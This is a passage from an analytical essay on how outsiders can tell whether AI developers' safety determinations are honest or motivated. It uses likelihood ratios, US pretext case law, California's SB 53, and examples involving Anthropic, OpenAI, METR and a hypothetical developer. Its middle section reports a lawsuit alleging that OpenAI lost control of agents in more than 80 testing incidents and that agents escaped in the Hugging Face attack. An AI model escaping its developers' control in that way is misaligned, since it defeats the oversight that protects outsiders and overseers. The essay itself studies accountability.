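More access also makes evaluators more dependent on the company. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Anthropic's conflict rules exclude relatives and partners but not friends.

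METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey, its evidence on misalignment and its view of the automated research threshold, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. METR is also financially independent of Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority, because everything METR can do at Anthropic depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to make. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, since it wrote in its policy that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether the justifications are adequate. That would give outsiders a veto, which would probably need a law to last.

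Delay is the strongest reason for a developer to resist such a veto. METR published its November review almost four months after the date that Anthropic's report covered. In August, OpenAI publicly warned about Astra within days of seeing worrying early results, and waiting for an outside panel could have made things worse.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by letting strict decisions take effect immediately and requiring outside agreement only for lenient ones. Calder could let a reviewer impose a two-week hold on any release that depends on a rule-out. At the earlier figure of $50 million for a three-month delay, each hold would cost about $8 million. If a missed danger costs $5 billion, the holds are worthwhile if they prevent more than about one missed danger per 650 releases held.

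The reviewer might object too often, because people would blame it for approving a dangerous model but seldom for delaying a harmless one. Calder could therefore let its board end the hold early or refuse to extend it, as long as the board publishes the reviewer's objection alongside its own reasons.

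## Weighing the signs together

An outsider examining all five features of a real decision will usually find some that look good and others that look bad. Suppose Calder relaxed its rule on refused questions shortly before a release and told nobody outside the company. Suppose it also recorded its tester's objection and, this time, answered the tester's actual point. The undisclosed change suggests the staff were steering the decision toward release, but their answer to the objection is evidence against that.

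### How much each sign is worth

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. If a sign appears in 40 percent of motivated decisions and 10 percent of honest ones, the ratio is 4, so seeing the sign quadruples the odds that the decision was motivated. A ratio below 1 favors honesty, and a ratio of 1 means the sign is irrelevant.

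The probabilities below are invented, because nobody has measured how often honest and motivated developers do these things. "Motivated" covers both sincere rationalization and deliberate pretext.

| Sign | Motivated decisions | Honest decisions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced lenient rule change | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Dissent recorded and answered | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

An outsider who starts with even odds multiplies them by 4 and then by 0.4, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62 percent that the decision was motivated. Suppose there are 100 motivated decisions and 100 honest ones. Forty of the motivated decisions and 10 of the honest ones involve a quiet rule change. Dissent also gets a proper answer in 8 of those 40 and 5 of those 10. Calder's decision is one of these 13, of which 8 are motivated.

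The 62 percent estimate is less precise than it looks. It drops to 44 percent if honest developers quietly relax their rules 20 percent of the time instead of 10. It also depends on the starting point. Someone who began with a 20 percent chance that the judgment was motivated should end at 29 percent, and someone who began at 80 percent should end at 86. They still disagree, but they can now argue about something specific, such as how often honest developers change a rule without announcing it.

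### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios works only if the signs are independent among honest decisions and also among motivated ones. Suppose the outsider notices that Calder gave no public reason for relaxing its rule, and that unexplained changes also occur in 40 percent of motivated decisions and 10 percent of honest ones. The estimate should stay at 62 percent, because a company that doesn't announce a change can hardly explain it in public, so the missing explanation adds nothing once the outsider knows that the change was unannounced. Multiplying by 4 again would wrongly raise the estimate to 86 percent.

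Other signs overlap only partly. Suppose a former employee complains to a newspaper about the change. Secrecy annoys people whatever the motive, so among developers that quietly relaxed a rule, such complaints might follow 30 percent of motivated decisions and 20 percent of honest ones. That ratio of 1.5 raises the estimate to 71 percent. For each new sign, the outsider has to ask how much more likely it is if the decision was motivated than if it was honest, given everything they already know.

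METR objected to the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, to the follow-up conversations with only the more worried employees, and to the report's treatment of a missing reply as a negative one. All three faults favored the convenient answer. If careless mistakes were equally likely to favor either answer, all three would favor the convenient one one time in eight. That is suggestive but not rare, and since all three came from a single survey, they may not have been separate mistakes.

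News reports can overlap too. The Next Web repeated the Financial Times' story about OpenAI's preparedness team without asking the company, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

### Six lenient calls in a row

Suppose a developer has placed six models in a row below a threshold. Honest developers usually place more models below a threshold than above it, because many models are small or only slightly better than the last one and really are below it. If an honest developer places each model below the threshold nine times in ten, the chance of six in a row is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. If above and below were equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 64, or under 2 percent.

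Suppose also that a motivated developer makes lenient calls 99 percent of the time, so the chance of six lenient calls in a row is about 94 percent. An outsider who starts at even odds should then raise their estimate that the developer is motivated to 64 percent if an honest developer would be lenient 90 percent of the time, but to 98 percent if an honest developer would be lenient half the time. A critic who counts lenient calls therefore most needs an estimate of how many an honest developer would have made.

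Under the same assumptions, honest developers make a strict call 10 percent of the time and motivated developers 1 percent, so a single strict call favors honesty by 10 to 1. Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4 therefore deserves more weight than any one of its rule-outs, although the company had already done much of the work those protections required.

An outsider can learn more from a run of lenient calls by counting only the close ones, where an impartial judge might have gone either way. There won't be many, and four close calls would all go the lenient way by chance 1 time in 16. The calls also have to be separate judgments. When Anthropic rated Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by comparing them with more capable models, it was partly relying on judgments it had already made.

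### How American courts infer pretext

Courts often have to decide whether a stated reason was the real one, usually without direct evidence of what anyone was thinking. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, sued an aircraft maker that had laid him off and then refused to rehire him. The company cited his part in an illegal protest that blocked traffic to its plant. The US Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

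1. The employee presents basic facts that make discrimination plausible, such as being qualified for a job that stayed open after the rejection.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the decision.
3. The employee tries to show that the reason is a pretext.

The Court told Green that it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. Unequal treatment of similar cases has since been standard evidence of pretext. Green lost when his case went back to the trial court.

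Later cases added other signs. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, the Court wrote that departures from normal procedure may suggest an improper purpose, but it found too little evidence that the suburb had one. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), about a Georgia murder trial, the Court relied partly on shifts over time in the prosecutors' main explanations when it found that they had excluded Black jurors because of their race.

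Judges treat these signs as evidence, not proof. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't automatically win by showing that the employer's stated reason was false, since the employer might be hiding something other than discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), it added that a false reason, together with the employee's initial evidence, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

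Outsiders have to apply this test carefully. A change of explanation is suspicious when the new one replaces one that has failed, but OpenAI's two reasons for its summer training pause could both have been true from the start.

Pretext doctrine is also poorly suited to detecting sincere rationalization. Many federal appeals courts ask whether an employer honestly believed its stated reason, even if that reason was mistaken. A safety team that had talked itself into a rule-out would pass that test. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), the First Circuit held that federal discrimination law also covers evaluations influenced by unconscious bias. Whether bias influenced an evaluation is closer to what an outsider needs to know about a developer.

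Government agencies face stricter rules about their reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission had blocked a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganization. The commission had based its decision on earlier court rulings, but the justices thought those rulings did not support it. The commission's lawyers could not defend the decision in court with a better argument. The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in 1947.

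An outsider can apply the same test to Anthropic's rule-out for Opus 4.6. The months of public use that reassured METR came after the rule-out, so they can't show that the company reasoned well at the time. Under a rule like *Chenery*, Anthropic could still have made a new determination based on that evidence.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose after the Federal Communications Commission began to treat isolated swear words on television as violations, having tolerated them for years. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. It must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

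OpenAI's February reading of its safeguard rule would be a borderline case under that standard. OpenAI published the reading with a rationale, but it called the reading a clarification and so avoided having to justify a change. Critics who found the original wording clear would say OpenAI owed them a justification.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the available evidence could have supported adding the question, but it sent the decision back because the only reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived", and the government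 then dropped the question.

The census case shows that whether a decision is sound and whether its stated reason is the real one are separate questions, which people often confuse when they discuss AI developers. Calder's model may be safe even if Calder's stated reason for releasing it is a cover for the launch date. Ross's reason failed because the challengers obtained emails and drafts in the lawsuit, and outsiders rarely get such records from an AI company. These rules for agencies don't bind private developers either, but an outsider can ask the same questions.

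### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 is the law that comes closest to regulating a developer's stated reasons. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law forbids a developer of the most advanced models from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances".

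The exception requires a statement to be both in good faith and reasonable, so honesty alone isn't enough. If Calder's chief executive thinks the model is over the threshold but publicly blames an unreliable test, the statement isn't in good faith. If Calder's staff have sincerely talked themselves into a rule-out, their statement is in good faith, but a court could still find it unreasonable, for example because they ignored an easy test. The law can therefore apply to some motivated rationalization without proof of what the staff secretly believed. But it covers only what a developer communicates, so a badly reasoned determination doesn't break this rule if the developer describes it accurately.

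A misleading statement also has to be material, which in law usually means it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Anthropic misreported its Opus 4.6 survey by counting a missing reply as a no, but a court might find the difference between 15 and 16 answers immaterial, or the mistake honest and reasonable.

Legislators added the good-faith exception by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. They also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and the final law allows up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law requires very little, since a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

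No public case appears to have tested the exception by early December 2026. The closest is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws.

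The state may have had good reasons to rely on older laws. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the numbers are right, the crucial question is how OpenAI chose which 27 to disclose. A rule written beforehand, such as disclosing only incidents that affected outsiders, would be much less suspicious than case-by-case choices that left out the worst incidents.

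OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. A spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is a different failure from missing one, but the state may never have to prove which happened, because the unfair competition law generally doesn't require proof of intent. So even if California wins on every claim, outsiders might still be unsure about OpenAI's motives.

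The law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents once, the total would be $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could use another count, such as the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how the company tests its models could cost far more than the fines.

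### Paying for a decision

Anyone can claim to take risk seriously, so such a claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, made this objection to an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI development. He told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

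Actions are better evidence when they require a sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal can separate two kinds of people when it is harder for one kind to send. For example, a difficult degree could reveal a worker's ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find it too much trouble. Suppose 60 percent of honest developers and 40 percent of motivated ones would accept a minor delay, while 30 percent of honest ones and 5 percent of motivated ones would accept a major one. Accepting the minor delay would favor honesty by only 1.5 to 1, while accepting the major one would favor it by 6 to 1.

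Anthropic provided a real example on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

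The delay did much less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic is continuing its other research while the training run is delayed, so it can keep finding better methods.

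The group expected more from a separate experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the company did this throughout a period of very rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, but that isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its rivals.

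These estimates measure the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic. A company could lose much revenue from a late product while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. An outsider needs to know the cost to judge Anthropic's motives, but it is hard to estimate. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished training one generation of models and planned to use the computing power for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay cost little. Another reader replied that using such a public statement as a cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside would blow the whistle.

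Anthropic's share price gives a rough clue to how much the delay hurt the company. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, although they were reacting to the whole essay and perhaps to other news. Anthropic also couldn't have counted on that reaction when it decided to wait.

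Amodei had another reason to act, because *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called in September for developers to slow down. After that, even a company that cared only about its reputation would have wanted something to show for it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claimed that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered the record mixed, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

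In April, after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, Mowshowitz tried to set his own standard in advance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Few critics make such promises, but he didn't define "extended" or "importantly", so he and Anthropic could honestly disagree about whether a six-week pause qualifies.

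The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety. It is weaker evidence about how the company judges thresholds, because no threshold required it. Anthropic chose the delay's length and timing, and could have skipped it without contradicting any rating of a model. OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out Critical for Astra is more relevant to how a company judges thresholds, because the rating itself led to new restrictions.

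Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, raised a related objection to earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. If Anthropic had published its training schedule and security requirements in October, outsiders could have checked in January how much time the company had lost to the delay and whether it had met the requirements before it started training.

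### When everyone knows the criteria

Once developers know how outsiders judge them, they can imitate the signs of good faith. Suppose Calder's competitors learn that outsiders give credit for answering dissent. In the example at the start, motivated developers answered it 20 percent of the time and honest ones 50 percent. If motivated developers raise their share to 45 percent, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.9. A quiet rule change combined with an answered objection then implies a 78 percent chance that the developer is motivated, up from 62 percent. This also hurts honest developers, because their records now do little to distinguish them.

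A developer can also be lenient in a part of the process that outsiders don't check. Calder could register a cut-off, apply it consistently, record every objection and hire an outside reviewer, then assign its least experienced employee to write the test prompts. The model would score 55 percent, and all five features would still look good. Outsiders therefore need to ask how much effort went into getting the model to perform well, and occasionally rerun a test themselves.

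Selective disclosure is easier still. If Calder makes ten determinations a year and publishes detailed records of only the best three, readers will think too well of it even if every record is accurate. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his remark about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A developer could reduce the problem by listing all its determinations, including those whose details it has to keep private.

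Signs are harder to fake when faking them takes nearly as much effort and sacrifice as being honest. A record of three releases delayed because of dissent is much harder to produce for show than a thank-you note to a dissenter. Faking the signs can also have good effects. The political theorist Jon Elster described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which people who have to give respectable reasons in public are often partly constrained by them. If Calder registers precise criteria only to impress regulators, its tester can still point to them when the company breaks them.

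Critics can misuse the criteria as well. Suppose a critic looks for 20 bad signs, each of which appears in 10 percent of honest decisions. If the signs are independent, 88 percent of honest decisions will show at least one, and the average honest decision will show two. A critic who searches long enough and reports only the signs they found is doing what Calder did when it reran a test until the score looked right. Critics should choose their signs before they look at a decision, then report how many they checked.

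### Two sets of decisions side by side

The table applies the five criteria to Anthropic's rule-out for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and to OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions from February to September. It can't rank the two companies, because Anthropic's column covers a single determination and OpenAI's covers several, including some strict ones. The unknown entries don't count against either company by default. If honest and motivated developers both keep their internal objections private, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A missing record becomes suspicious when a developer could easily publish the information and has already published similar information that was favorable.

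| Criterion | Anthropic's automated-research rule-out | OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Partly. The tests had rule-out lines, but Anthropic had not decided how many worried survey answers would prevent a rule-out | Partly. The thresholds were in writing, but OpenAI published its reading of the autonomy condition with the first rating it affected |
| Consistency across models | Weak. The survey covered a different mix of staff from the one for Opus 4.5 | Mixed. The written thresholds stayed the same. Unknown: why the Hugging Face intruder got no published rating |
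| Inconclusive results | Lenient. Anthropic ruled out the threshold despite a "gray zone" | Strict on hacking ability for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, lenient on autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Dissent | Anthropic published the split in survey answers. Unknown: the worried employees' reasons in their own words | Unknown: whether anyone objected, and how OpenAI answered |
| Decision rights | Anthropic decided, and METR reviewed the evidence afterwards. Unknown: whether anyone inside tried to stop the rule-out | Leadership decides, on the advice of a group it appoints. Unknown: the result of the promised framework review of the Hugging Face attack |
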